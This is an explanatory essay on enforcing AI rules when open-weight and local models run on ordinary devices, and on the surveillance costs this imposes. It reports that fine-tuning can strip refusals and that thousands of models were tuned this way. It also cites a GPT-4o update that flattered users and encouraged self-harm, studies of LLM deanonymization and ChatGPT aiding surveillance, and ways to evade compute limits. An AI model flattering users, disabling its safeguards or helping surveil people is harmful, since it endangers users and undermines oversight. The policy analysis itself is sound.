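# Enforcing rules on widespread AI, and what it costs in surveillance

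## What commodity AI is and where rules can reach it

Commodity AI is artificial intelligence cheap and common enough to run on ordinary devices and products, with no single operator in charge of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a network signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. No company receives the photograph or can refuse the request.

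Enforcing a rule about AI requires someone who can detect violations and someone who can act on them. When a model runs in a company's data centre, the company can do both. When it runs on a phone, often only the owner knows what they are using it for, so a government that enforces the rule there may end up watching the owner. How often governments must choose between watching owners and leaving the rule unenforced depends on how models get from laboratories to phones and who handles them along the way.

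### Training a model, running it and giving it away

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. During training, the developer feeds text or other data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses the weights to compute an answer to a user's request without changing them.

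Training a model takes far more computing power, or compute, than running it. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that OpenAI used 5.5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train gpt-oss-20b, a small model it published in August 2025. A top gaming graphics card running at its peak of roughly a hundred trillion operations a second would take about 170 years to do that many. Running the model mostly requires enough memory. Its roughly 22 billion weights take up 12 gigabytes when stored at around half a byte each, as Epoch AI assumes for compressed models, and working memory brings the total to about 21 gigabytes. That fits within the 24 gigabytes on an RTX 4090, a gaming card.

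Running AI models takes a lot of compute in total. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve its products and the other half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But running models breaks into many millions of small jobs, any of which can go to a different machine, while a large training run usually needs a big, power-hungry site that is hard to hide. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on an existing model, falls in between. It can teach the model a speciality or train away its refusals.

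Who can see how a model is used depends on where its weights are. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can read requests, refuse some, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A local model runs on the user's machine, where no provider sees the requests.

People often treat "open-weight" and "local" as the same thing, and they are not. A cloud company can host an open-weight model, and many people use them that way. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different hosts, eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 were open-weight, by Mozilla's count. Those users do have a provider who could refuse them, though they can switch to another host or download the file. The strongest open models also do not fit on a home computer. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion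 weights, which at half a byte each would fill four of the largest gaming cards before the model did any work. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out, this confines misuse of the very largest open models mainly to people with money and expertise. (One of the two organisations behind that framework, Z.ai, is itself a developer of open-weight models.)

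Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which now has over 3 million downloads a month. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but every existing copy would have kept working.

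The developer also can't repair those copies, since a fix reaches only the people who choose to install it. Users can easily switch off any filter that comes with the weights, and fine-tuning can undo the refusals trained into them. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Withdrawing a model from the main download sites still makes it harder for casual users to find. The developer's lack of control is also a large part of why people want these models. A clinic, for example, can run one on its own premises without patient data leaving the building.

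### How far behind the open models are

This matters because the models people can keep for themselves are capable. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, could run open models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch worked out the largest model that would fit on the card, about 40 billion weights, then compared the score trend for the strongest open models of that size with the trend at the frontier. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests; a little over 7 months on two exam-style tests of knowledge and reasoning; and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers.

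The researchers warn that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on human votes is consistent with that. The calculation also assumes fairly short exchanges; long chains of reasoning use up the card's memory and leave room only for a smaller model. The finding is also more than a year old. On the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model of any size 3 points behind the closed leader, the best that runs on one server 10 points behind, and the best that runs on one graphics processor 23 points behind. Limiting a model to one card still weakens it considerably.

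Without the size limit, the gap is shorter. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. It measured this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The test for catching up was generous, since an open model counted as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of re-scorings on resampled data. If the open model must score strictly higher, the gap is six months.

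Open-weight models may be more than six months behind the frontier. They tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot train them on. In 2026 their lag has been roughly eight to ten months on private benchmarks, compared with four to six on public ones. The leading closed laboratories also do not always release their most capable models, so the true lag may be longer than the measured one.

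Later measurements mostly land between three and seven months:

- On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, 93 days behind and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind. The comparison covers only models on public sale.
- On hacking skills, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
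- In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached the figure in the title with a newer open model, GLM-5.3.

AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. The gap also roughly indicates how long a provider's refusal can keep users from getting an answer. If every hosted model declines a request today, a determined user with a good server can probably get an answer from an open model within a year. A user with one gaming card can probably do so some time later, since the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. The evidence doesn't support a firmer forecast. In April 2026 two closed models made unusually large jumps in hacking ability, and AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat them.

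### Who handles AI on its way to the user

An enforcement point is the person, company or machine on which a rule is enforced. There are several kinds, from the chip factory to the phone and its owner.

The chain starts with very few firms. Epoch AI tracks flagship AI chips from six of them: Amazon, AMD, Cambricon, Google, Huawei and Nvidia. A chip maker knows what it sold and to whom, but ordinarily knows nothing about what the buyer computes. Phone and laptop processors can also run small models, and the six firms do not include every company that makes them.

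Data centres are nearly as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips they rent and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers how cloud companies could also verify customers' identities, account for the compute each one uses and classify their workloads. Much of the computing they would monitor has nothing to do with the most advanced models. The five leading developers used about 6 million of the perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents (multiples of one common data-centre chip) in operation at the end of 2025. The first figure is the sum of central estimates in the Epoch AI explorer, and the second is Epoch AI's best guess. Chip making and cloud hosting are chokepoints, meaning that many users depend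 on them and few firms control them, so proposals for licensing usually start there.

Those five developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. The developer of a hosted model can see the training data, the test results and, after release, every request. The developer of an open-weight model can see as much before release but very little afterwards. Many other people adapt published models, and Hugging Face (2026) counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

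Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, is also an enforcement point. It has 13 million users and more than 2 million public models, but the 200 most popular models account for almost half of all downloads, so checking only a few hundred would cover much of the traffic. Hugging Face can track who uploads a model and how often people download it, but it cannot see what people do with a model after downloading it or stop them from sharing it.

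Nobody has a good count of the product makers, the firms that build AI models into products such as cars, toys and accounting software. Hugging Face says there are thousands of applications built on open models. A maker knows which model it chose and what it set the product up to do, but after the sale it sees only what the product sends back, which may be nothing. Even more workplaces deploy AI. An employer controls its own machines and can usually log what staff do on them.

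The last group is the users. OpenAI alone serves around a billion. Nobody knows how many people run models locally, because they don't have to tell anyone. Users know what they use a model for, but those who break a rule have no reason to report it.

Rules on how people use AI are hard to enforce because the firms few enough to supervise mostly cannot see that use, and the people who can see it are far too numerous to supervise. Hosted models are the main exception because a single company handles every request, which is no longer true with commodity AI.

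### Rules on training, release, use and outcomes

Which of these parties a government has to deal with depends on what its rule is about.

A rule on training applies before the finished model exists. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its developer, once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. To enforce this, an authority needs a compute figure from the developer or a cloud company, but no information about users. However, Kembery (2024) argued in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that such thresholds assume big, visible computing and would overlook small, hidden and open models. Estimates from Epoch AI support this. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. It scored within two points of GPT-5, whose training took perhaps eleven times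 as much (the GPT-5 figure is a much rougher estimate).

Rules on release govern whether and how a developer may hand over a model. Tse and colleagues propose that developers voluntarily set a stricter test threshold for releasing an open-weight model than a hosted one, because nobody can monitor or withdraw an open-weight model later. An authority enforcing such a rule would inspect developers and perhaps sharing sites, but again not users. Its powers would also end at the country's border, and Chinese developers made seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's August top ten.

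A rule on use forbids doing a particular thing with AI, whatever the model. The AI Act, for instance, bars employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. To enforce such a rule, the authority has to learn what somebody did with a system, and this need creates the pressure to watch people.

Rules on outcomes prohibit a harm regardless of the tool used to cause it. Breaking into a company's network is a crime with or without an AI model's help, and the police start from the damaged network and work backwards. This requires no surveillance beforehand, but enforcement begins only after the harm is done, which is tolerable for a stolen customer list and much less so for an engineered epidemic.

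### A robot vacuum cleaner and an office assistant

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has a camera and a small onboard model that recognises furniture, pets and people, and a rule says it must not identify visitors by their faces. No cloud company is involved, and the model's developer cannot track the model after release. But the manufacturer chose the model and wrote the software, so it can comply before the first sale. An inspector can check by buying one in a shop and having a few volunteers walk past it in a laboratory, which takes no information from anybody's home. To catch an owner who installs different software, an authority would have to know what is running on machines inside people's houses, or see the pictures. Few governments would think the offence worth that surveillance, and they would lose little by not pursuing it.

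Rules are harder to enforce on the office assistant, because it can do almost anything with text. Suppose a firm gives its staff a program that reads email, drafts replies and summarises meetings, and the rule to be enforced is the ban on inferring workers' emotions. If the program uses a hosted model, the provider could refuse when a manager asks which of the team sounds resentful, but it would have to examine the manager's requests and the staff emails attached to them. The employer has logs but is also the likely offender. A labour inspector could ask how the firm configured the software and read a sample of the logs, but that sample would include the emails of workers the rule protects.

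If the firm moves to an open-weight model on its own server, no outside provider is involved, but the firm still has logs and can still be inspected. If the manager instead pastes the emails into a local model on a personal laptop, there is no record in the firm's logs and nothing for an inspector to find at the firm. The only evidence is on the laptop, among everything else its owner keeps there. To find it, an authority would have to search the laptop or have installed monitoring on it beforehand.

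## What counts as a surveillance cost

A surveillance cost is the loss of privacy and freedom caused by collecting the information needed to enforce a rule. Searching a manager's laptop after a complaint might lead to the same evidence and the same fine as monitoring every laptop in the country. But the monitoring would have a much higher surveillance cost, because it would put millions of people under observation to catch one manager.

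### The parts of the cost

A real search makes the parts easier to see. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on the phones inside a given area at a given time. Google had such data because a service called Location History logged a phone's position every two minutes or so, for more than 500 million users. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes what happened in enough detail to go through it part by part:

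- How many people come under observation. Google gave the police records of 19 users.
- Whether suspicion came first. It didn't. The police had nothing on any of the 19 except that their phones had been within 150 metres of the building.
- What the watcher collects. For all 19 it was an hour of positions, accurate to about 20 metres. For nine of them the police then got two hours of movements anywhere, which included trips to private homes, a school and a hospital.
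- Whether a name is attached. Google held back names until the last step, when the police had cut the list to three.
- Who sees the information. Here it was Google, then the local police, then federal prosecutors.
- How long somebody keeps it. The police applied for the warrant 25 days after the robbery, and the records were still there.
- What else it could serve for. A geofence drawn around a credit union works just as well around a protest march.
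- How often it errs. Google named three people, and the government charged one of them, Okello Chatrie.

The European Court of Human Rights looks for much the same items in any surveillance law. According to *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, the law must state which offences justify surveillance, which people it can reach, how long it can last, how officials may examine and share the data, and when they must erase it.

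No accepted measure combines the items on this checklist into a single surveillance cost. For example, there is no agreed way to decide whether logging 500 million people and looking at 19 is worse than reading one person's diary. Improving one item can also worsen another, since a system that removes names usually has to collect data from more people to be useful. The best anyone can do is compare two ways of enforcing the same rule, item by item, and see whether one is worse on nearly all of them.

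Surveillance cost is easy to confuse with other costs of a rule. Under a rule that robot vacuum cleaners must not identify visitors by their faces, the maker has to document its software and pay for a laboratory test. These are compliance costs, and they reveal nothing about any household. An owner who would have liked the machine to greet friends by name loses some freedom, but that loss would be just as large if no inspector ever checked.

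Surveillance costs also include the freedom people give up because they think someone may be watching. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, reasoned that when phone and internet companies keep records of their users without telling them, the users are likely to feel they live under "constant surveillance".

### What detection buys

Governments accept these losses because information raises the chance of catching people. In the standard economic account of deterrence, a person tempted to break a rule compares the gain with the expected penalty:

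expected penalty = probability of detection × penalty

Suppose 10,000 firms could each save €20,000 a year by ignoring some rule about AI. The fine is €100,000, and inspectors visit 500 firms a year and always spot a violation. A firm that breaks the rule then has a 5% chance of being fined, so its expected penalty is €5,000, much less than it saves. To deter firms through inspections alone, officials would have to make more than 2,000 visits a year, raising the chance of a fine above 20%. On each extra visit, an official reads another firm's logs, probably including its staff's messages.

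The government can get the same deterrence without the extra visits. If it raises the fine to €500,000 and leaves inspections unchanged, the expected penalty is €25,000 and cheating no longer pays. It can also inspect fewer parties. If the 10,000 firms all buy their software from 40 suppliers, and a supplier can build the rule into the product, then 40 visits a year cover everybody. Detection is certain, so any fine larger than a supplier's gain from cheating is enough.

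Higher penalties have limits as a deterrent. A small firm cannot pay more than it has, judges dislike punishments out of proportion to the offence, and criminologists have generally found that people respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment. A fine also will not deter someone who plans to kill a great many people and does not expect to survive. The state has to find that person before the act, which is the usual reason for proposals to watch everybody.

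### Looking for one person in ten million

Suppose an AI service has 1.2 billion users and 120 of them, or 1 in 10 million, are planning an attack. Suppose also that an excellent detector reads every user's requests, catching 99% of the planners and wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else.

The detector finds about 119 of the 120 planners. It also flags 0.1% of the nearly 1.2 billion other users, or about 1.2 million innocent people. That is roughly 10,000 innocent people for each planner it finds, so a flagged person has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a planner.

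Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would find only one more planner. Reducing false alarms matters far more, but even a tenfold cut would leave 120,000 innocent people flagged, or 1,000 for each planner. The detector would flag equal numbers of innocent people and planners only if it wrongly flagged 1 person in 10 million.

A second check does better in theory. If an equally good detector reviewed everyone flagged, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 1,200 innocent people and 118 planners would remain. In practice, two detectors will often wrongly flag the same novelist or toxicologist. The second check also generally involves reading more about each of the 1.2 million people flagged than the first did. If human analysts did it at an hour per person, it would take more than 600 of them a full year.

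Prior suspicion makes an alarm more reliable, and by much more than a better detector does. If a tip narrows the search to 1,000 people, one of whom is the planner, the same detector will almost certainly flag the planner, along with about one innocent person. Prior suspicion therefore matters in practice as well as in law, because it determines whether an alarm is useful.

### What it costs to watch someone

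For a long time, the expense of surveillance did much to protect privacy. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which police had tracked a suspect's car with a GPS device for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito joked that the eighteenth-century equivalent would have needed a very tiny constable hiding in a coach, and wrote that long surveillance used to take so many officers that police rarely attempted it. His opinion gave no cost figures, but *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) did.

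"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates the hourly cost of each technique for secretly following one vehicle in a federal investigation. It puts an FBI agent at $50 an hour, based on an average pay package of about $131,000 and 2,600 working hours a year. A covert tail needs about five agents in five cars, so that one can always take over when the target turns. A radio beeper, the tracking device of the 1980s, needs two agents in one car nearby. A GPS device needs two agents for two hours, to fit it and remove it, plus a $40 monthly fee. The estimates exclude the cost of reviewing the data afterwards. They also exclude equipment, because police spread its price over many cases.

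| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Two agents in a car with a beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the vehicle | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $0.04 | $30 |

From this they proposed a rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes the same surveillance at least ten times cheaper. In that case, they argued, the law should require a warrant or some other safeguard to replace the barrier that expense used to provide. The beeper, a bit over twice as cheap as the five cars, passes this test, but GPS, nearly 300 times cheaper than the beeper, fails it. Both results match how the Supreme Court had decided the cases. Bankston and Soltani admit that drawing the line at ten is somewhat arbitrary. They answer the objection that the rule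 punishes police for efficiency by saying that improvement is welcome but a sudden jump in police power needs new limits. A court can look up the numbers their test requires, whereas a rival proposal by the law professor Paul Ohm, that solving a crime should take as long on average as it used to, would be much harder to apply.

The dollar figure measures only part of the cost of surveillance. Tracking a suspected drug dealer for a month costs $240, the same as tracking a teacher picked at random, but most people would object far more to tracking the teacher. The figure is a good measure of how many people a police force could afford to watch if nothing else limited it.

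### What AI has done to the price

Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of reviewing the data. In 2014, people still had to read the messages and work out who wrote them. Language models now do much of that work.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify the person behind an anonymous online profile. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, handles and links, gave the agent a summary of what each person had written, and let it search the web. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess on the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, where a human investigator might need hours. At Bankston and Soltani's $50 an hour, two hours of human work costs $100, so the agent is roughly 25 to 100 times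 cheaper, which is well past their threshold.

There are reasons to discount the result a little. The researchers acknowledge that people who openly link to their LinkedIn page are probably easier to identify than people who are hiding. In a harder test on partly redacted interviews with scientists about their work, the agent identified 9 of the 33 it tried and apparently got two wrong. The base-rate problem also applies here. Lermen and colleagues point out that if the person is probably not among the candidates, any name the system offers is probably false. Because the system is cheap to run, a police force could use it on every critic of the government, and it would accuse a lot of strangers.

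Building the tools has become easier too. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) put 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance to the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026, and got substantive guidance for 33 of them. The requests covered topics such as camera networks, facial recognition and working out who is behind an account. Hussain chose them to explore what the system would produce, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT complies in general, and advice is not a working system. But in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China whose operators had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for spotting human rights protests on social media and passing the results to the Chinese authorities.

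### Where courts draw the line

The main American test comes from *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained a week of a suspect's phone location records from a wireless carrier without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and generally requires police to get a warrant from a judge first. The Court said that people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their movements. The records were cheap to consult, covered everybody, suspected or not, and let police trace past movements. The government had relied on older rulings that people lose their privacy in whatever they hand to a company, such as bank records and dialled phone numbers. The Court refused to extend those rulings to phone location records, because they reveal far more and people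 who carry a phone can't really avoid sharing them.

*Carpenter* left open whether a shorter period would count. In June 2026, in the case about the Midlothian robbery, the Court held by six votes to three that two hours of Location History was enough. Chatrie had switched the service on, but the majority did not think that mattered, given how often Google prompts users to do so. The dissenters thought that two hours was too brief and that Chatrie had given the data to Google voluntarily. The Court sent the question of whether the geofence warrant was valid back to the appeals court.

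Neither case involved conversations with an AI model, but the majority compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A defence lawyer will surely argue that chatbot logs belong on that list.

The American cases concern the moment when police obtain the data. EU law also applies earlier, when a company stores it. A 2006 directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's locations and communications, but not the content of those communications, for six months to two years. The CJEU struck it down in 2014. Under its test, a government may order companies to keep such data only if a law provides for it, the measure is strictly necessary for a legitimate aim, and the intrusion is proportionate to the importance of that aim. The directive failed the necessity requirement because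 it covered people with no connection to any crime, put no proper limits on who could consult the records, and set the same range of storage periods for every kind of data.

Later rulings applied proportionality by roughly matching the data a government may order companies to keep to the seriousness of the threat. If there is a genuine threat to national security, it may order them to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time. To fight serious crime, it may order them to keep this data only for particular groups or places, because the CJEU held that keeping everyone's "exceeds the limits of what is strictly necessary". For ordinary crime, it may order them to keep basic details such as names and addresses.

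Police forces and several governments dislike this. Estonia has called the criteria for targeting impractical, Slovakia has argued that judges neglect the rights of crime victims, and Europol has complained that companies routinely delete records before investigators ask for them. The targeting can also be nominal. Berthélémy and Lund (2026) point out in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet* that Belgium's geographical criteria cover almost the whole country, and that in France and Denmark the national security exception has become permanent in practice.

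In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court, proposed letting governments order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data after all, provided the companies stored the different kinds so separately that nobody could combine them into a picture of a person's life (CJEU, *Retention of electronic communications data*, 2026). The opinion is not binding, and the judges have yet to rule. Berthélémy and Lund, who work for digital rights groups, object that the court has always treated storage as an intrusion in itself, whether or not anyone looks at the data. A duty on AI companies to keep every conversation in case it is needed later would raise the same issue, and conversations reveal more than phone records do.

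### The case for AI use that nobody can observe

Some people think no information should be collected about how people use AI. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists to use AI, makes that case in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in November 2026. Gladstein describes a dissident, perhaps in Iran, India or Thailand, who has to plan a protest alone before dawn and can do it only with AI. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read what she types, her government can ask the company for it, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal it. If she runs an open-weight model on her own machine, no company has her messages to hand over. In the same way, a journalist can do a newsroom's work without exposing sources, and election monitors can plan without the ruling party learning their plans.

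Gladstein adds that hosted models usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which shuts out billions of people, many of them under authoritarian governments. Those governments already use AI to watch and censor people, so activists without it fall further behind. Activists the foundation has worked with have built apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

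Much of this is persuasive, and it fits the parts of surveillance cost well. If no one makes a record, no one can keep it too long, leak it or use it for a new purpose. But the word "only" is too strong, because people planned protests before chatbots existed. Gladstein also concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to be the assistants activists need. A local model protects a dissident from the AI company and anyone who can pressure it, but much less from police who seize a laptop with the conversations still on it.

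An obvious objection is that criminals get the same privacy. In July 2025, Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' phones, and it now says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. The change protects bystanders near a robbery, but it also protects the robber. Similarly, when people run AI models on their own devices, a dissident's protest plan and a fraudster's script for cheating pensioners are equally hidden from outsiders.

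Private AI stops providers from seeing requests, and how much that counts against it depends on what else can expose a criminal. A fraudster still has to contact victims and collect the money, and police can trace both. Losing early warning of an engineered epidemic is serious because acting after the harm is too late. Providers' ability to see requests sometimes protects dissidents, too. OpenAI was able to ban the accounts behind a protest-monitoring tool because the operators used a hosted model.

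## The argument that AI rules require watching personal computers

The dissident in Gladstein's example has privacy because nobody else can see what her machine computes. In 2023 two AI researchers argued that laws meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would end that privacy for everyone. Jeremy Howard, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), warned in July that such laws could work only with "global surveillance of all computers". In November Julian Togelius, in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (2023), set the argument out more fully. Put in order, it goes like this:

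1. AI methods run on any computer.
2. A rule aimed at one method, or at models above a certain size, will fail, because people will get the same capability another way.
3. So an effective rule has to cover what people compute on their own devices.
4. Enforcing that rule means monitoring those devices.
5. Monitoring them is intolerable.
6. So governments should drop such rules and regulate products instead.

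Togelius starts with nuclear arms control, which people often propose as a model for controlling AI. Building a bomb takes uranium, costly centrifuges and thousands of workers, so inspectors have a good chance of detecting it. Training a neural network comes down to multiplying large tables of numbers, which any laptop can do. The methods also keep changing. Researchers have solved planning problems with tree search, constraint solvers and evolutionary algorithms, so if a law banned one method, they would switch to another. Togelius thinks a cap on the number of weights would fail for the same reason, since future systems might consist of many small models working together, or might keep most of their knowledge in ordinary databases.

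Howard described how people might get around a limit on computing power. Gamers own the same kind of processors that developers use to train models, and Howard wrote that in 2023 the world had more computing capacity for games than for AI. Volunteers could install a small program and train a model together over the internet. Howard also quoted the AI policy researcher Yonadav Shavit, who had written that exhaustive enforcement in hardware would require "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers". Shavit responded to this problem differently, proposing to monitor large stocks of specialised AI chips and leave consumer devices alone.

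The argument is about rules on developing powerful models. Neither writer objects to rules on products such as credit scoring or cancer diagnosis, so the argument does not apply to the ban on face recognition in a robot vacuum cleaner.

### Training a large model at home

Any computer can do the arithmetic needed to train an AI model, but one gaming card would need well over a century to train even a small model such as gpt-oss-20b. The argument therefore depends on whether many people could pool their machines, as Howard expected.

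Pooling personal computers to train a large model is hard because each machine works on part of the data or part of the model, and they have to combine their results before each adjustment of the weights. Chips in a data centre do this over links many thousands of times faster than home broadband. Most phones and laptops also have too little memory for a large model, so each could hold only part of it and would spend most of its time waiting for the others.

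In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommended a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development, which it called Plan A. In *AI 2040*, the group's scenario describing the deal, the two governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Many readers called the plan a surveillance state. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario but is not a listed author, answered them in the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026).

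According to Alexander, the planners estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together, or 300 to 600 million devices if there are about six billion in total. Howard's precedents, Folding@home and SETI@home, borrowed volunteers' idle computers to simulate proteins and search for alien radio signals, but neither came close to that number. Alexander can just about imagine the Chinese government attempting it, but not in secret.

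The largest successful decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even it used specialised AI chips spread over several places. Home computers seem to be a poor substitute for those chips, judging by the rental market. A reader of Astral Codex Ten looked into renting out an idle gaming card for AI training and found that it would earn a few dollars a month, barely more than the cost of the electricity.

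The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists advantages that computing power has for an enforcer over data and algorithms. Large clusters are big enough to detect, suppliers can withhold hardware more easily than anyone can withhold a copied file, and officials can measure how much computing a machine does. A rule based on total arithmetic avoids Togelius's objection to counting weights, because splitting one large model into fifty small ones makes each model smaller but does not by itself reduce the arithmetic needed to train them all.

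### Rules for chip factories and data centres

If training a frontier model takes a data centre, a government can enforce its rule there and leave homes alone. That is the idea behind the rules in Plan A, which Alexander lists:

- Factories that make AI chips register with the government and accept inspections.
- Companies that buy the chips do the same, and need permission to resell them.
- Data centres that host the chips register and prove that they are secure against cyber-attack.
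- The chips eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China stop them.
- Data centres that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and can prove that they are running the code they claim to run.

None of this involves private computers. Alexander expects it to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent, and guesses that it would move the chip industry from the middle of American industries, ranked by regulatory burden, to about the 95th percentile.

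Alexander compares the rules with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, but the system has not produced a police state. A month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, though doctors and patients deal with a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages.

The comparison is a good answer to people who think that inspecting factories leads straight to tyranny. But pharmacies also enter each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The database holds medical information about named patients whom nobody suspects of anything. The medicine rules are therefore more intrusive than Plan A's chip rules, because they follow the product to the person who takes it, whereas the chip rules stop at the data centre. A similar system for AI use would record what each person asked.

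Governments would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports that the planners expect to trace 98.5% of them, mostly from sales records and the power consumption of large sites. The missing 1.5% would be about 240,000 of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Anyone hiding that many chips for one secret project would need warehouses and power lines, so an inspector looking for them would have no reason to start with people's homes.

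### A limit that shrinks every year

Some of the strongest supporters of AI controls doubt that home computers will stay too far behind to be dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Four of its staff drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored site.

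An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Running without a break, 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone breaking the rules with 16 chips could not do much quickly.

However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third each year because researchers find better methods. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the limit at the same rate. The table shows how the limit would fall, counting a top gaming card as a tenth of an H100.

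| Years of progress | Limit in H100-equivalents | The same limit in gaming cards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 160 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 53 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.07 | fewer than 1 |

After three years a single H100 would be over the limit, and after five years a good gaming computer would be too. If governments left the limit at 16 chips, someone cheating three years from now could do in under four weeks what takes two years today. The same arithmetic weakens Alexander's reassurance about phones. After three years, 0.2 to 0.4% of the world's devices could train a model as good as today's frontier models. After a little over six years, a run no bigger than today's largest decentralised run would be enough.

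These dates depend on a cautious starting point. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they set their ban low on purpose. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can already download, took four to five times as much compute as the treaty would allow. If the danger starts at a hundred times the banned level, the same trend would take about four more years to get there. The trend may also slow once governments restrict large clusters, since researchers make some of their discoveries through large experiments.

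The compute needed could also fall suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by an estimated factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another advance of that size would lower a limit of 16 chips to about two, perhaps with little warning.

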